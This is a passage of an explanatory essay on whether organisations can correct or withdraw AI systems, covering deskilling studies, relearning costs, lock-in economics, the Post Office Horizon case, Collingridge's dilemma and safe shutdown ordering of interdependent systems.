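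Losing a fifth of their detection rate in three months would be remarkably fast for such experienced doctors, and the fall could have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the data did not include inspection times. The biggest falls were at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

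The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. When the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance AI had already weakened. But the same figures could arise if the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find.

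*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Mori also worked on the Polish study. This time the measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

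| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the estimated odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower, with a 95% interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This makes a lasting loss of skill as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but does not rule out a smaller one. The AI also hadn't improved the experienced doctors' results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors did benefit from it, but they were still learning, and improvement from practice could have hidden some loss of skill. Some of them also performed very few examinations in the last phase.

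Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so a doctor's attention might slip while AI is part of the routine and recover once it is gone. A hospital that withdrew its AI for months would be closer to the Norwegian case. But the Norwegian averages cover a long period, so they might not show poor performance in the first two weeks, when a sudden withdrawal would do the most damage.

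Other studies of colonoscopy are also more reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe three years of data, collected by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI did not decline after doctors began using it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that work, calls this a reassuring signal, although doctors could have improved for unrelated reasons over three years. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that training with AI improved doctors' later performance, but it evaluated only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

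### Skills that people never learn

Colonoscopy studies of experienced doctors test whether people lose a skill they already have. Beginners may never learn such a skill, because AI does the work they would have learned from. This failure to learn is easier to study, since an experimenter can give AI to half of a group of learners and then test everyone without it.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial with 52 programmers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. None of the programmers had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the full answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

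The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. The score gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

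Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants left all the coding to it and finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more able or curious programmers may have been the ones who asked about concepts. The trial also tested people immediately after one short session, so it is weak evidence of what a year of work with AI would do to them.

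Fan's review finds similar variation in other fields. In a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students, those who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions produced no detectable loss. In another experiment with 211 people, access to an assistant improved scores on later tests without AI, and most of the gain remained after a week. Fan concludes that none of these findings supports a claim about whole populations, because the trials are small and the large datasets on AI use do not record what people can do without it.

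There is also some evidence that people give up more readily after they lose AI help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading experiment with 168 participants. Once the AI was removed, people who had been using it solved 76% of the final problems, compared with 89% for those who had never had it, and skipped more of them. The experiment tested people moments after the AI disappeared, so annoyance or surprise may explain some of the difference. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), however, cites an experiment that detected no later loss of skill.

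### Software written mostly by AI

People have handed over more work in software than in any other field. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into a shared project) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If the figure is right, Anthropic's engineers went from writing nearly all of this code to less than a fifth of it in about 15 months.

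But this figure does not show how well they could work without Claude. If engineers who used to write 100 units of code a month still write 100 while AI adds 400, AI's share is 80% and the engineers have lost no practice. If they now write only 20 and AI writes 80, the share is the same but they have lost most of their practice. The figure also leaves out who designed the software and how carefully anyone read the AI's code before accepting it. Anthropic is also reporting on its own product. Many of its engineers learned to program before AI wrote much code, so they may be in the same position as Bainbridge's former manual operators.

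Code that Claude has written would also keep running if Claude were switched off, but the company would need people who understood it when something broke or needed changing.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this with 54 computer science students who had to build a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half could use a coding agent, an AI that edits the program directly. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group produced more accurate programs in less time but scored much lower on questions about how their code worked.

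Both groups then had to add features with only the limited chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, but only because they began with more complete programs. Among students whose first programs were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. Students with more programming knowledge understood their code better whichever tool they used, so an experienced team might cope better than a class of beginners. But the study covered one session with a small program, while a company would have years of AI-written code to maintain.

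Among working programmers, the evidence is weaker. In the survey described in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software* (2026), developers said that with AI they read less documentation, stepped through code less often to see what it did, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. Yet they reported almost no change in how much they found and fixed bugs or solved hard problems independently. People can misjudge such changes in themselves, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that evidence of lost skill in software engineering is limited to self-reports and industry usage data. A company could get better evidence by switching off its AI for a day, giving engineers a real fault to repair, and recording how long they took. Repeating the test every year would show whether they were getting slower.

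### Drills and the time it takes to relearn

One reply is that people can keep a skill by practising it. Airline pilots still rehearse emergencies in simulators, although computers do much of the flying. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, says that the remedy for a lost skill is straightforward in principle, because people can resume the practice that AI displaced. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. She thought a crude simulator was enough to teach operators how a process behaves, but that they needed a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so people also need practice in solving unfamiliar problems.

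A hospital could make its rotas by hand on one working day a month, giving up about 5% of the time the AI saves. These drills would keep the schedulers in practice and show whether there were enough of them. But drills are easiest to cut when the AI has worked well for years, although Bainbridge thought the most reliable automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. An organisation that bought AI to reduce its staff will probably keep up the drills only if a customer or the law requires them.

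The comparison with aviation has limits. A pilot who takes over from the autopilot is already on board and has to fly only until the aircraft lands, perhaps for an hour or two. A hospital that withdraws its AI may have to manage without it for months, with a full load of patients and fewer staff than it had before it adopted AI. Bainbridge distinguished processes that people can simply shut down from those they must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. A hospital must likewise keep treating patients, whereas a company that loses the AI that generates its advertisements can publish fewer of them while its staff relearn the work.

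The other reply is that people can relearn a skill after the AI is withdrawn. How much this helps depends on how long relearning takes. Suppose that withdrawing its AI costs the hospital group £1 million in the first week, and that the weekly loss then falls steadily to zero as staff relearn the work. The total cost is about £4 million if relearning takes 8 weeks and about £30 million if it takes 60. In the earlier hospital example, this same increase in cost raised the group's threshold for stopping from 0.8% to 6%. In the economic model, slow relearning keeps σ, the ease of substitution, low for longer.

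The hospital may also reach a point where it cannot continue without the AI, whatever the probability of harm. If it has enough money and temporary staff for only 12 weeks and recovery takes 60, it will have to switch the AI back on or close wards.

The colonoscopy studies suggest that experienced people might recover quickly, although neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study measured how long recovery took. Training new people takes longer. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees needed 325 colonoscopies for adequate detection in male patients and 539 in female patients. A trainee who performed ten a week would need about a year to reach 500. Trainees also need supervision from experienced doctors, who can examine fewer of their own patients while they teach.

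Relearning therefore works better in the first years after an organisation adopts AI, when most of its staff have done the work before. A retired scheduler might be able to return to work within a week. Once most of those people are gone, the organisation has to train beginners and may have trouble finding anyone to teach them.

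## Switching costs and why they grow before harm is known

A hospital that can no longer draw up its rotas by hand may still be able to buy a different system. Its decision depends partly on the switching cost, which comes on top of any difference in price or quality. The hospital would have to copy years of records into a new format, reconnect its payroll and pharmacy software, and retrain its staff. These costs usually grow the longer an organisation uses a system, and evidence that the system is harmful may take years to appear.

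### How users get stuck

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes two forces that bind customers to a seller whose product is incompatible with its rivals', a result economists call lock-in. Switching costs bind each customer separately. Network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it, also bind customers to one another.

If moving to a rival would cost a hospital £2 million, its current supplier can charge up to £2 million more than the rival before the hospital would save money by leaving. Suppliers know this, so they attract new customers with introductory offers and recover the money later.

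Network effects can keep people on a worse system even when switching is easy. Suppose a system's value to each user equals its quality plus 10 times the share of other users on it. The old system has a quality of 5, the new one has a quality of 8, and switching subtracts 2 from that value.

| What a user does | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stays, like everyone else | 5 + 10 | 15 |
| Moves alone | 8 + 0 − 2 | 6 |
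| Moves with everyone else | 8 + 10 − 2 | 16 |

Users would each gain 1 if they all moved together, but anyone who moves alone loses 9, so they all stay with the worse system. A newcomer with nothing to convert also picks the old system, because it offers 15 and the new one offers 8. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing course alone. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* points out that people can remain in such an equilibrium even though another arrangement would be better for them.

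A user gains from moving only if more than 45% of the others move too, so the outcome depends on what users expect the others to do. A modest subsidy may change nothing. If a government paid each user 3 to move, which is more than the moving cost, the first person to move would still lose 6.

The users can be stuck even after they learn that the old system is harming them. If the harm lowers the value of staying by a further 8 for each user, staying is worth 7. Moving together would leave everyone 9 better off, but a user who moves alone still gets 6, which is 1 less than staying. C in the correction condition is therefore much higher for a user who acts alone than for a group that can act together.

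### The typewriter keyboard

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied what happens when people choose one after another between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the most efficient. Nobody could predict the winner from ordinary knowledge of supply and demand, and standard taxes or subsidies would not easily dislodge it. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), pointed out that such lock-in can happen even if every individual chooses perfectly rationally.

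The theory's best-known example comes from *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys of his typewriter because the metal arms that struck the paper kept jamming. The gun maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout now called QWERTY. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Inventors were already building typewriters without those metal arms, so the original reason for the layout was disappearing. One rival keyboard, the "Ideal", had a main row of ten letters that could spell more than 70% of English words.

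Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was adapted from the start to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and learners wanted the layout that most employers had. Employers also had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

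David compares the process to drawing coloured balls from an urn and returning each one along with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red ball and one white, and the first draw is red, the chance of drawing red next is two in three. In this simple version, each colour's share can settle at any level. If the feedback is strong enough, one colour's share approaches 100%, but nobody can predict which colour.

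Changing layouts became harder for typists but cheaper for manufacturers, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY as an option. An office could then leave Remington for another maker without retraining anyone, but the same competition had made QWERTY itself harder to abandon.

### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

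In *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (1995), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this theory, distinguished three claims that people conflate when they say that history determines which technology wins. The first is that an early event may decide between equally good options. The second is that people may make a sensible choice that they later regret because of something they could not have known. The third is that people may stay with an inferior product even though a better one is available and worth the cost of switching. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two situations are common, but argue that only the third would be a market error that someone could correct, and that it depends on restrictive and implausible assumptions.

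One reason to expect such errors to be rare is that a large gain from switching is also a business opportunity. In the worked example, the new system's seller could pay early users to move. If users consider only their immediate position, the seller has to pay the first 45% of them an average of 4.5 each. That is about 2 per user across the whole market, which exceeds the gain of 1 per user, so the seller may not bother. If the new system's quality were 12 instead of 8, the payments would average about 0.6 per user across the market and the gain would be 5. The worse the old system is by comparison, the easier it should be for someone to profit by organising the move. The seller could also ask users for a promise that binds them only if enough others sign up, which might cost it very little.

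The evidence for QWERTY's inferiority is also disputed. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard became so much faster that the gain covered the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. But Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, call it a misconception that QWERTY was less efficient than the alternatives. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes laboratory experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case of participants remaining stuck with an inferior product. Their result counts against the idea that network effects automatically lead to lock-in, although laboratory participants do not have years of records to convert or skills to relearn.

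In a later reply to his critics, David argued that the economic importance of lock-in is hard to measure because that requires judging what would have happened otherwise. This is fair, but it also means that neither side can easily show how large the problem is.

The objection is a good reason not to assume that a popular AI product has trapped its users, but it is less reassuring about harm to other people. If an AI system endangers strangers, its users may not pay extra for a safer one, in which case a rival cannot profit from organising the move. Margolis and Liebowitz also set aside choices that were sensible at the time, because they do not count a lack of foresight as a market failure. Those choices still matter for correcting AI, since people could adopt a system for good reasons, discover a danger ten years later and find that leaving has become very expensive.

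### Changing AI models

Some AI products look easy to leave. Several vendors of language models accept requests in much the same format, so a programmer may only have to change an address, an access key and the name of the model to switch vendors. Routing services make switching easier still by sending each request to one of several vendors' models, according to price, availability or the type of task.

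Switching models is also harder once people have built up data and work around one of them. An assistant that has stored two years of someone's preferences and past projects may be more useful to them than a better model without that information. A firm that has built a model into its other software has to retest each connection when it changes models. If its staff refined their instructions until one model handled insurance claims reliably, another model may make different mistakes with the same instructions.

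Suppose an insurer has built 40 such workflows, and moving each one takes an engineer two weeks of testing at £2,000 a week. The move costs £160,000, even if changing the connection to the model takes only an afternoon. If the insurer adds another 40 workflows every year, the switching cost rises by £160,000 a year, even if the vendors' interfaces stay similar.

Data on how often customers change models would help show how much switching costs matter, but a simple count could overstate how easily firms can switch. The count would be high for a firm that tries every new model but leaves its claims system on an old one, and for a firm that keeps upgrading to new versions of the same vendor's model. More useful data would show what share of established workflows firms had moved to a different vendor, and how long the work took.

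Even if customers often switched vendors, they might still be unable to do without AI. The US government's order to stop using Claude, for instance, left rival models available. Suppose the hospital group from the earlier examples can move its scheduling to a rival model for £1 million, but would lose £30 million if it had to do without AI. With a potential harm of £500 million, it would leave the vendor once it put the probability of harm above 0.2%. If every available model had the same flaw, switching would not help, and the group would give up AI only once it put the probability above 6%, as before.

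Competition between AI vendors makes it easy to leave any one of them, but it may make it harder to escape a flaw that all their systems share. A hospital that can replace its supplier within a week has less reason to keep its human schedulers, whom it would need if every supplier's system had the same flaw. An office that used typewriters was in a similar position, because it could choose between makers but its typists knew only one keyboard.

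Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably make their products incompatible too often, and favour public policy that promotes compatibility. For AI, such a policy would make it easier to correct a single vendor's product. To deal with a flaw that several products share, a regulator would also need some alternatives different enough not to have it.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office's Horizon accounting system is a clear example of people keeping a harmful system that could not resist being changed or switched off. Fujitsu supplied and ran the software. According to *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026), by the law firm Freeths, errors had appeared as early as 1996, but by 1999 the Post Office was using Horizon across the country.

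The software made it look as if money was missing from branches, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran them responsible. The Independent's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted between 1999 and 2015. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that more than 700 branch managers received criminal convictions. Some went to prison and others lost all their money. Moore's *Why is Fujitsu still winning government contracts after the Post Office scandal?* describes the first part of the public inquiry's report, which found a real possibility that 13 suicides were linked to the affair.

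For years, two things hindered the correction of Horizon more than the cost of replacing it. The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters for the shortfalls, so it gave too low a probability (p in the correction condition) to the software being at fault. Most of the harm also fell on the subpostmasters, and H left out most of their losses. Freeths points out that the Post Office gained millions of pounds by making them repay money that was never missing, and criticises it for noting the profit without asking where it came from.

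Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses* reports that the Post Office also spent £100 million defending the system in court, in the group litigation that subpostmasters brought in 2018 and 2019. The subpostmasters won. The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year* reports that the High Court ruled in 2019 that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects, and that there was a material risk it had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

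After the ruling, the cost of leaving became the more important obstacle. The Post Office tried to build its own replacement (NBIT) but dropped the project as costs and complexity grew. It agreed to pay up to £72 million to continue the Horizon contract for the year to March 2026, and then £47 million for the following year. That contract runs until at least seven years after the ruling. The Post Office told Moore that it had been trying to leave Horizon for years, but could not switch it off one day and have a new system running the next. A government spokesperson quoted by The London Economic blamed past under-investment, which they said could not be fixed overnight.

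At the end of June 2026, the Post Office delayed signing the contract for a new branch till system to replace Horizon for the third time (Computer Weekly, *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time*, 2026). In August, the American software company OneView Commerce (2026) announced that it had signed the contract, worth £141 million before tax. The company will introduce the system in phases but did not give a completion date.

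In the meantime, the consulting firm Accenture and OneView will take over running Horizon from Fujitsu, according to LBC's *Post Office names Fujitsu’s replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system*. The Post Office will therefore change vendors before it replaces the system. Its branches will keep using Horizon, and staff will see no immediate change.

By the end of September 2026, the government had paid about £1,731 million in compensation to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That is about 12 times the value of OneView's new contract. The Post Office could have avoided this harm even without replacing Horizon earlier, by investigating the faults, telling the courts about them and no longer demanding money from subpostmasters. The wrongful prosecutions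 ended in 2015, although Horizon remained in service.

The continued use of Horizon also does not prove that the present version is as dangerous as the earlier ones. The Post Office has changed the software, and the people involved now know that its figures can be wrong. Keeping it for a few more years may be reasonable, because thousands of branches need some way to record their transactions.

Horizon is a single, notorious case, so it is a poor guide to how often such things happen. It is still useful evidence because critics of lock-in claims are most confident about private markets, and the Post Office is state-owned. *Path Dependence* (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1998) found no empirical support for claims that private markets get locked into inferior options, but noted that less is known about other settings. A subpostmaster who distrusted Horizon could not choose different accounting software,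 and many people affected by AI decisions in hospitals, courts or benefit offices would have just as little choice.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Horizon's faults were present from the start, but the proof came after the Post Office had built its operations around the software. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this general problem the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its social effects. By the time those effects are apparent, the technology is often too embedded in society and the economy to control easily.

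The table gives an invented example. The possible harm, H, is always 100. The cost of correction, C, starts at 2 and doubles every year, while evidence gradually raises the probability of harm, p, from 1% to 35%.

| Year | Cost of correction (C) | Probability of harm (p) | Expected harm (p × H) | Probability needed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1% | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 4 | 2% | 2 | 4% |
| 2 | 8 | 5% | 5 | 8% |
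| 3 | 16 | 10% | 10 | 16% |
| 4 | 32 | 20% | 20 | 32% |
| 5 | 64 | 35% | 35 | 64% |

Expected harm never exceeds the cost of correction, so a decision-maker who follows the correction condition never acts. The evidence available by year 5 would have easily justified correction in year 2, when a 35% probability of harm would have meant an expected harm of 35 against a cost of 8. Nobody ignores the evidence or acts out of self-interest, and each year's decision is reasonable given what people know at the time. Yet they end up with a 35% chance of a harm they could once have avoided at a much lower cost.

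In year 5, they can still act if the evidence is strong enough, because near-certainty would make the expected harm almost 100, well above the switching cost of 64. For harms that give clear warnings, the dilemma therefore raises the standard of proof without making correction impossible. But if the cost doubles again, it reaches 128 in year 6, and even certainty is no longer enough to justify correction. For some dangers, near-certainty may also come only after the harm has begun and correction can no longer prevent it.

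The example also assumes that the harm, H, stays the same while the cost of correction, C, grows, but a system that spreads can usually harm more people. If H also doubled every year, the expected harm in year 2 would be 5% of 400, or 20, and the decision-maker would act. Horizon's potential harm grew as it reached more branches. The harm of human extinction could not grow like this, so it could not offset a rising C.

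Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can reverse or adapt when they turn out to be wrong. He did not think better prediction would solve the problem. He also examined how entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and large scale make mature technologies inflexible. In the example, if the organisation had kept a fallback that held C at 8 from year 2 onwards, it would have acted in year 3, when expected harm reached 10.

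### Slower adoption when people may be unable to go back

Slower adoption also keeps C low while people learn about a danger. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built an economic model to work out how much slower adoption should be. In the model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and if it does, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. For example, they suggest that schools may be unable to remove ChatGPT even if it becomes clear that it harms learning.

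With their simplest assumption about how well the new technology suits each sector, society should adopt it in a sector when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left-hand side is the immediate gain, where N and O are the output the sector would produce with the new and old technologies. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate of disaster if it is, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. Their product is the yearly risk of becoming trapped. The brackets contain the long-term loss from being trapped, where δ is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

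Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that the technology is disastrous. If it is, they assume that the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, that half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and that the yearly damage in a sector is between one and five times its output. As time passes without a disaster, people lower their estimate of the probability from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. With these figures, the formula gives the best share of sectors to have adopted the technology by each date.

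| Years without a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. A more promising technology spreads more slowly in the model because its capacity for damage grows along with its output, and because a few years' delay loses relatively little if the benefits will be enormous for a very long time. When the damage in a sector is smaller than the output the technology produces there, the result reverses, and faster growth is a reason for faster adoption.

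Private firms adopt too quickly because they do not bear all the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, firms bear only the square root of the damage multiple, so a firm in a sector where damage would be four times output counts only twice output. With growth of 2.6%, the formula gives adoption in 92% of sectors by year 30, while the best share for society is 29%. Sectors can also adopt in the wrong order, if those that do most harm to society are those where firms lose least. Acemoglu and Lensman mention that social media companies might profit from AI disinformation that damages democracy.

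A tax could make firms take account of the rest of the damage. For the sector with damage of four times output, the paper's formula gives a tax of 71% of the new technology's output at the start, falling to 30% after 20 years without a disaster. Regulators would need a separate rate for each sector, because a uniform tax slows adoption without changing the order in which sectors adopt the technology. If they lacked the information to do this, they could temporarily ban the technology in only the sectors where it might do the most harm.

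In the model, being able to go back also justifies faster adoption. If the chance of being trapped were 10% instead of 50%, the best share of adopters in year 20 would be 78%, a level that takes about 40 years to reach at 50%. People who want AI to spread quickly therefore have a reason to pay for fallbacks, even if they think a disaster is unlikely.

These exact timetables deserve little confidence. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the figures are hugely uncertain, and they leave out measures that could prevent harmful uses and might therefore justify faster adoption. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. If people discover some harms only through use, waiting everywhere would postpone the discovery. A few schools could use an AI tutor for several years while others kept teaching without it, which would produce evidence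 and preserve a working alternative.

Another simplification is that the chance of being trapped stays at 50% whether a sector adopted the technology last month or 30 years ago. Collingridge's argument and the evidence about lost skills both suggest that it should rise with time. If it does, 20 years without apparent harm would make people more confident that the technology was safe, but would also make it harder for the sectors already using it to leave if they turned out to be wrong.

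## Interdependence among systems that cannot be stopped one at a time

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector has its own chance of being unable to give up AI. This assumption fits a school, which can stop using an AI tutor without affecting the hospital next door. But a bank that switches off the AI behind its payments also holds up the shops and warehouses waiting for the money. This interdependence makes stopping any one system more disruptive, and there may be no order in which people can safely stop them all.

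### The order in which to stop things

An engineer can map such a network by drawing each system as a point, with an arrow from it to every system whose output it needs. The table describes an invented network of five AI systems.

| System | Needs the output of | Value of its own work per day | Daily loss if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Payments | £1 million | £1 million |
| Logistics | Payments | £3 million | £3 million |
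| Payments | Data-centre control | £2 million | £6 million |
| Data-centre control | Power dispatch | £1 million | £11 million |
| Power dispatch | Data-centre control | £4 million | £11 million |

Customer service needs payment records to issue refunds, and logistics releases goods once customers have paid. Payments run on computers that the data-centre control system cools and manages. Those computers need a steady supply of electricity, which power dispatch maintains by deciding how much each power station generates. The power-dispatch software runs in the data centre.

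Operators can safely stop a system once no other running system depends on it. They can begin with customer service and logistics, in either order. Nothing still running then depends on payments, so they can stop payments next. That leaves data-centre control and power dispatch, which depend on each other, so stopping either one makes the other fail.

If a network has no loops, operators can always stop its systems in a safe order. They start with any system and check whether another depends on it. If one does, they move to that one and check again. Without a loop, this search never returns to a system it has already visited, so it must end at one that no other system depends on. The operators stop that system and repeat the search on the rest. In a loop, every system has another that depends on it, so none can safely be stopped first.

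Restarting raises the same problem in reverse, because a system can start only when everything it needs is already running. Payments cannot restart until data-centre control is running, but data-centre control and power dispatch each need the other to be running first.

The last column of the table shows how this affects the correction condition. Data-centre control does only £1 million of work a day, but stopping it stops the whole network. Suppose its owners fear a harm of £500 million, a repair takes two days, and they would bear all the losses. They would stop the system once they put the probability of harm above 0.4% if they counted only its own lost work, but that threshold rises to 4.4% if they count everything that would stop with it.

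The loop can add a cost that does not come from any one of the five systems. If engineers need another five days to arrange an outside power supply before they can restart anything, the total loss rises from £22 million to £77 million.

Removing one dependency is enough to break this loop. If the data centre has generators with fuel for 48 hours, it can run without power dispatch for that long. Operators can then stop power dispatch first and data-centre control second, make the repair, and restart them in the opposite order before the fuel runs out. Staff who could run power dispatch by hand would also break the loop, if their telephones and control panels didn't depend on the data centre.

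The loop is also less of an obstacle to replacing a system than to withdrawing it. Engineers can often run a new version beside the old one and move the work across while both are running. This doesn't help if every available version has the same flaw. A real network may also have many more loops than this one, but its dependencies are rarely all or nothing. For example, a warehouse that loses its payment system might keep sending goods to customers it trusts and bill them later.

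### Complexity and tight coupling

A safe shutdown order is useful only if operators know which systems depend on which and have time to follow it. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow named two features that make this difficult. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that the parts have little slack between them, so trouble spreads quickly. A system with both will eventually have an accident in which several small failures combine, even if each part has a backup. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, though they may be rare.

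In an example from outside computing, an oil rig drilling in Lake Peigneur, Louisiana, broke into a salt mine beneath the lake in 1980. Encyclopedia.com's article *Normal Accidents* describes how the lake drained within seven hours and the canal connecting it to the Gulf of Mexico flowed backwards. Nobody died. The people running the rig and the mine did not understand how their operations were connected and did not communicate adequately.

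If a map of the dependencies among AI systems omits one, a shutdown sequence that looks safe could be dangerous. Operators might stop the payments system after checking with customer service and logistics, then learn an hour later that a pharmacy system had also been using payment records to spot duplicate prescriptions. Loose coupling would give them time to recover. If the pharmacy kept a copy of the previous day's records, its staff might have most of a day to restore the connection before anyone came to harm.

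People can make a system less complex and less tightly coupled, as seems to have happened in air traffic control as its organisation and equipment improved. Other researchers have disputed how inevitable these accidents are, pointing to organisations that have run hazardous systems safely for long periods.

### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

Engineers and lawmakers have had to arrange safe stops for many older machines. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) distinguishes four kinds of stop, using the examples of an escalator, a process plant, a railway and agentic AI. The escalator is the simplest because anyone nearby can see the danger and press the button, and stopping at once is usually safe. But somebody still has to press it. In February 2026, passengers at a station in Massachusetts passed a man caught at the bottom of an escalator for more than 20 minutes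 before a transit employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later.

A chemical plant must be shut down in sequence. It holds material that may be hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction, so cutting the power or closing the wrong valve can cause an explosion or leak. Engineers therefore plan the order of a shutdown in advance and build several layers of protection. First, operators respond to alarms. If a measurement such as pressure crosses a set limit, an automatic system closes valves and brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical barriers protect against failures that the automatic system misses. Plants are also commonly designed so that a loss of power or signal moves them towards the safe state.

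Trained operators carry out the shutdown sequence, but someone else may be the one who notices the danger. After a refinery fire in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and gave the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. These arrangements all depend on somebody recognising the problem. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, staff attributed several alarms to a familiar fault, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers.

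Some AI systems would also need to be shut down in sequence. A hospital agent halted while changing a drug order might have cancelled the old order without placing the new one. Perez notes that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to deal with each of them.

Stopping one train safely also requires action elsewhere on the railway, because the train behind may run into it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and to lay small explosive charges on the rail as he went. When the wheels of an approaching train set one off, its driver had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If he saw no further signal, he had to assume there was danger ahead. As trains became faster, guards could no longer walk far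 enough in time, and railways adopted radio, telephones and a clip that makes the signalling system treat a stretch of track as occupied.

This need to coordinate also limits what passengers can do. If someone pulls the alarm between stations on a modern train, the driver can continue to a platform where people can get out safely. The system can fail even when the alarm works. In 2013, passengers pulled the alarm when smoke filled a carriage near Holland Park station on the London Underground. They saw little or no response, and about 13 climbed out onto the track.

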